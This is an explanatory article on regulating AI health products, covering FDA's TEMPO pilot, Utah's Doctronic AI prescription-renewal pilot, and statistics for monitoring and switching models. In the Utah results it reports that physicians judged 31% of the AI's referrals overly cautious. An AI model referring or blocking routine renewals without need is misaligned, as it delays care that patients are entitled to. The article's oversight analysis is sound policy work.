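FDA is already making a limited version of this trade for some digital health products. Under FDA's *TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot*, a selected maker can offer its device without premarket authorisation, and FDA may choose not to enforce requirements on research ethics review and informed consent. The device must be for patients under a clinician's supervision who have certain heart, kidney, metabolic, musculoskeletal or mental health conditions, and it must not have the potential to cause serious harm.

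The exemption applies only to care under ACCESS, a Medicare payment model that began in July 2026. According to Manatt's *Access Unlocked Part 2*, care providers must obtain enhanced consent from patients, which partly makes up for any consent requirement that FDA waives. FDA expects to choose about ten makers in each of four clinical areas.

In return, makers collect data on how patients fare. FDA suggests that makers propose performance goals, a statistical analysis plan and interim reports, perhaps every six months. It expects makers to use the data to apply for authorisation later.

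FDA's *Participant Selected for TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot* (2026) announced the first participant on 22 July. It is Dexcom, whose program helps people monitor their glucose and eating. FDA states on the page that it has not yet evaluated whether selected devices are effective for the uses in the pilot. Three more companies had joined by August, according to MedTech Dive. Cadence makes a tool for managing high blood pressure, SonderMind offers an app to use alongside therapy or medication for anxiety and depression, and Limbic provides therapy calls named Unpacked. A voice agent delivers the calls in 20-minute sessions, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Limbic selected to FDA pilot*.

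The pilot will produce more data than a maker could usually afford to collect before release, but the data may be hard to interpret. Many people seek therapy when they feel worst, and some would improve without it. If 45% of users recover and 35% would have recovered anyway, the service helps one user in ten, although its records show a 45% recovery rate. FDA's list of suggested information includes performance goals but not a comparison group, which would show how many people recover without the service.

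Six months is also a long time between reports. A service that makes 1,000 calls a week and gives harmful advice in 0.5% of them would give harmful advice about 130 times before a six-monthly report was due. Excluding devices that could cause serious harm matters more than the reporting schedule, and its value depends on whether FDA correctly identifies those devices before it has much evidence.

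### Doctronic's prescription renewals in Utah

Utah is running a riskier experiment. Since January 2026, the state has let the company Doctronic use AI to renew prescriptions, under a program that temporarily waives state rules for companies testing AI. The state cannot waive federal law, but FDA has signalled that it does not plan to intervene, according to Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

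A patient verifies their identity and photographs the pill bottle or label. The system checks a national prescription database, asks about side effects, allergies, other medicines and recent test results, and decides whether to renew the drug for 30, 60 or 90 days. It may not start a new prescription, change a dose or handle controlled drugs, and it must pass complicated cases to a doctor. The list of permitted drugs has about 190 entries, including blood thinners, antidepressants and contraceptives.

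#### The evidence before launch

Doctronic's proposal, attached to the Utah Department of Commerce's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), cites a study in which the AI's treatment plan matched the clinician's in 99.2% of 500 cases and its leading diagnosis matched in 81%. The cases were urgent-care appointments for new complaints. Renewing a prescription requires different skills, such as noticing that a patient on a blood-pressure drug is overdue for a kidney test, so the 99.2% figure is evidence about a different intended use. According to Managed Healthcare Executive (2026), the figure nevertheless convinced the company's founders that the system could renew prescriptions safely, and it impressed the state's commerce department.

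The agreement divides the pilot into three phases. The last column shows the 95% upper bound on the error rate if physicians reviewed one renewal for each patient and found no errors.

| Phase | Patients | Physician review | Upper bound with no errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | The first 250 | Every renewal, before the pharmacy receives it | 1.2% |
| Two | The next 1,000 | Every decision, afterwards | 0.3% |
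| Three | Everyone after that | 5% to 10% of renewals each month | Depends on the number reviewed |

The first 250 patients are the total across all nine classes of drug on the list. If the classes had equal numbers of patients, each would have about 28, and even a perfect record would leave an upper bound of about 10% on the error rate in each class. That is little reassurance about a blood thinner, where a wrong decision can lead to a stroke or severe bleeding.

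The agreement lists several benchmarks, including how often physicians agree with the AI, but sets no level the system must reach. One benchmark is the share of requests the AI approves, which a company can raise simply by making the system less strict.

#### The results since

In May, Utah published results from the first five months of its AI prescribing pilot. According to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In the other 9%, the physician wanted more information, such as laboratory results. The AI referred the remaining 28% to a physician, who considered 31% of those referrals overly cautious. Combining recommendations and referrals gives an overall agreement rate of about 85% (0.72 × 91% + 0.28 × 69%).

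Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports a higher figure, 97%, which counts a renewal as appropriate if either the first or a second physician approved it. The second physician reviewed only the cases that the first had questioned, so this step could raise the approval rate but never lower it. To catch mistaken approvals as well as mistaken objections, second physicians would also have to review a sample of the renewals that the first had approved.

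Even the 97% figure leaves about 216 renewals in every 10,000 requests that neither physician was ready to approve (0.72 × 3%). Physicians stop those renewals in phase one, but in phase three most would reach the pharmacy without a physician seeing them. Not all would be harmful. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, a status page from about three months into the pilot, rates the disagreements so far as carrying between no risk and minor-to-moderate risk. It records no serious safety incidents and no robust evidence of benefit yet. A system supervised this closely should have few incidents, so their absence is weak evidence of how safely it would work without supervision.

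Slides from the State of Utah report that reviewing clinicians agreed with Doctronic's AI as often as with each other. This comparison is sensible because doctors often differ over whether to order another test. But in an agreement rate, a dispute about a vitamin counts the same as one about a blood thinner, and Doctronic's own physicians did the reviews. Stanford FSI's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* reports that Michelle Mello, a professor of health policy and law, criticised the lack of a planned independent evaluation. The state has since begun one and has also removed a drug from the pilot's list.

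In April, 11 of the 14 members of the state's medical licensing board called for the pilot's immediate suspension. The Utah Department of Commerce refused in its *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), on the grounds that a physician was still reviewing every decision. The department will not be able to give that answer in phase two, when the review will come after the pharmacy has received the prescription.

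Doctronic's pilot was still in phase one in August. According to Fierce Healthcare, the company will check 10% of cases in phase two, although the agreement requires review of every decision. For 1,000 patients, that would mean 100 reviews instead of 1,000, and finding no errors would support an upper limit on the error rate of 3% instead of 0.3%. Co-founder Adam Oskowitz said the company could tune the system to approve more requests. If it does, the phase-one results will come from a version that patients no longer use.

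Utah's staged plan is a sound way to learn about a risky product, because physicians can catch errors while the uncertainty is greatest. Its main weakness is that it sets no pass mark, so nobody can tell whether 91% agreement is a reason to move to phase two or to stop.

### Noticing when a product gets worse

A maker might need all three kinds of monitoring listed in FDA's paper, because a change in the model can alter the failure rate on each kind of demand, and a change in the users can alter the mix of demands.

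| Check | What it can detect | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Re-running the premarket benchmarks against the original thresholds | Changes in the product's answers to the same questions | Changes in what people ask |
| Drift detection, such as tracking the mix of questions | New users or new kinds of demand | A change in the answers, unless the maker tracks those too |
| Independent clinicians' review of sampled outputs | A rise in the overall failure rate, whatever its cause | Rare failures and slow rises |

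Suppose a medicines chatbot fails on 1% of ordinary questions and 10% of questions about children's doses, which make up 5% of the total. Its overall failure rate is 1.45%. If a parenting website then recommends the chatbot and the share of children's questions rises to 15%, the failure rate becomes 2.35%. The benchmark results stay the same because the product has not changed.

Innolitics has proposed re-running a performance test every night to detect when a supplier changes its model without notice. This takes little work when software can grade the answers. But if each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, there will be about 18 false alarms a year on an unchanged product, so the maker needs a stricter threshold or a rule that requires several bad nights before raising an alarm. FDA also asks whether "machine-based supervisory agents" could do some of the monitoring, though these may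 miss the same errors as the product, as LLM judges can.

#### How many outputs clinicians have to review

Suppose the chatbot has a severe-failure rate of 1%, and the maker wants to notice if it rises to 2%. The maker wants at most a 5% chance of a false alarm and at least an 80% chance of catching the rise. The sample-size formula for acceptance tests gives about 790 outputs, with *p*₀ = 0.01 and *p*₁ = 0.02. Exact binomial probabilities give a slightly larger number, because failures come in whole numbers:

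1. Clinicians review 850 outputs chosen at random.
2. At a failure rate of 1%, they expect 8.5 failures, and the chance of finding 14 or more is about 5%.
3. At a failure rate of 2%, they expect 17, and the chance of finding 14 or more is about 80%.
4. The maker therefore investigates if clinicians find at least 14 failures.

The next table extends this to other rises, for a service that has 10,000 conversations a month and reviews 100 of them.

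| Rise in failure rate | Outputs to review | Failures that raise the alarm | Months needed | Extra failures in that time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% to 5% | 110 | 4 | 1.1 | 440 |
| 1% to 2% | 850 | 14 | 8.5 | 850 |
| 1% to 1.5% | 3,000 | 40 | 30 | 1,500 |

The smallest rise in the failure rate causes the most extra failures because clinicians take so long to notice it. The maker can shorten the delay by reviewing more outputs, or by focusing reviews on the riskiest kinds of question and weighting the results.

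Repeating the test also adds false alarms. A maker that reviews 850 outputs every month has a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. Cutting the monthly chance of a false alarm to 1% would take about 1,400 outputs, with an alarm at 24 failures. If graders wrongly flag 1% of sound outputs, the maker has to distinguish an apparent failure rate of 2% from one of 3%, which takes about 80% more reviews.

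If phase three of Utah's pilot handled 1,000 renewals a month, physicians would review 50 to 100 of them. At that rate, they would need 8.5 to 17 months to notice that the error rate had doubled from 1% to 2%, and the whole agreement lasts 12 months.

An alarm is useful only if the maker has already decided what to do when it goes off. In September 2025, FDA asked for views on triggers for reassessment, according to Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input on Real-World Performance of AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. A maker could, for example, commit to returning to full human review at 14 failures and to withdrawing the product if an investigation confirms that failures have risen.

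### Predetermined change control plans

Monitoring can detect changes that nobody planned. For planned changes, a maker can ask FDA to authorise a predetermined change control plan like UpDoc's. The maker can then release those changes without a new submission if they pass the plan's tests. Congress gave the agency this power in 2022. In its guidance on plans for AI devices, FDA asks for a description of the changes, a protocol for making and testing each one, and an assessment of their benefits and risks.

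Similarly, under the EU AI Act, a substantial change to a high-risk system normally requires a new assessment unless the maker specified the change at the first assessment.

It is hard to write a plan for a change that another company will design. A maker that plans to move to its supplier's next model won't know what that model will be like, but the plan could specify what any new model has to achieve, such as meeting the original limits on severe failures and needless referrals in a fresh sample of conversations. Whether FDA would accept such a plan is unsettled, and FDA asks in its paper how to handle changes that start with the supplier.

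FDA's quality rules require new verification after release when the design changes, but Lenz points out that a generative product may get worse without any separate change to trigger that verification. Plans do not fill this gap, and Lenz suggests that the rules themselves may need updating.

### When the supplier changes or retires the model

A product's maker can ask its supplier to keep running one named version of the model, which is called version pinning. This prevents the supplier from replacing the model without notice, though answers can still vary with the load on the supplier's servers. Pinning is temporary because suppliers eventually retire old versions. A maker that uses a model with downloadable weights can run it indefinitely on its own servers, but if the model was frozen in 2026, its answers will not reflect medical guidelines written in 2028 unless the product supplies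 them.

When the maker does have to switch, an equivalence test can show whether the new version performs about as well as the old one. Unlike a non-inferiority test, it checks for a difference in either direction. An apparent improvement can also be a problem, since a version that makes fewer severe errors may be doing so by refusing more questions. The test is more efficient if both versions answer the same requests:

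1. Draw *n* requests at random, send each to both versions, and have graders mark the answers without knowing which version wrote them.
2. Count the requests on which only the new version failed, *b*, and those on which only the old version failed, *c*.
3. Calculate the difference in failure rates, (*b* − *c*)/*n*, and its standard error, which is about √(*b* + *c*)/*n* when the difference is small.
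4. Accept the versions as equivalent if the difference plus and minus 1.645 standard errors stays within the margin.

Suppose the margin is one percentage point and both versions are tested on the same 900 requests. Seven requests fail only on the new version, and four fail only on the old one. The new version's failure rate is therefore 0.33 points higher, with a standard error of 0.37, and the interval runs from −0.27 to 0.94. The new version passes because the upper end is below the margin. If the counts were nine and four, the upper end would be 1.21 and the new version would not pass.

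If the versions disagree on 1% of requests and are equally good overall, about 860 requests give the test 80% power, far more than the 19 or so sessions per model in Limbic's study. The maker should also read the cases on which the versions disagree, because two versions with the same average can fail different people. If the old version failed on questions about hay fever and the new one fails on questions about blood thinners, equal failure rates don't show that the new version is as safe.

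FDA's paper suggests a voluntary Foundation Model Device Master File to help device makers learn about the models they build on. A supplier could give FDA confidential information in the file, and device makers could refer to it in their own applications with the supplier's permission. According to Innolitics, FDA's list of contents includes the model's architecture, the origins of its training data, its known failures in healthcare and the supplier's commitments to give notice of updates. Applied Clinical Trials (2026) notes that a file would not authorise the model for any use, and that device makers would still have to prove their own products safe and effective.

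FDA acknowledges that suppliers have limited incentive to disclose this information. A supplier whose model serves hundreds of millions of people may not want to take on obligations to FDA for a few device makers. The notice period may be the most useful item on the list. Grading two answers to each of 860 requests, at ten minutes an answer, takes about 290 hours, or almost five weeks for two clinicians each working 30 hours a week. A device maker with two weeks' notice would have to switch models before finishing the test or suspend the product.
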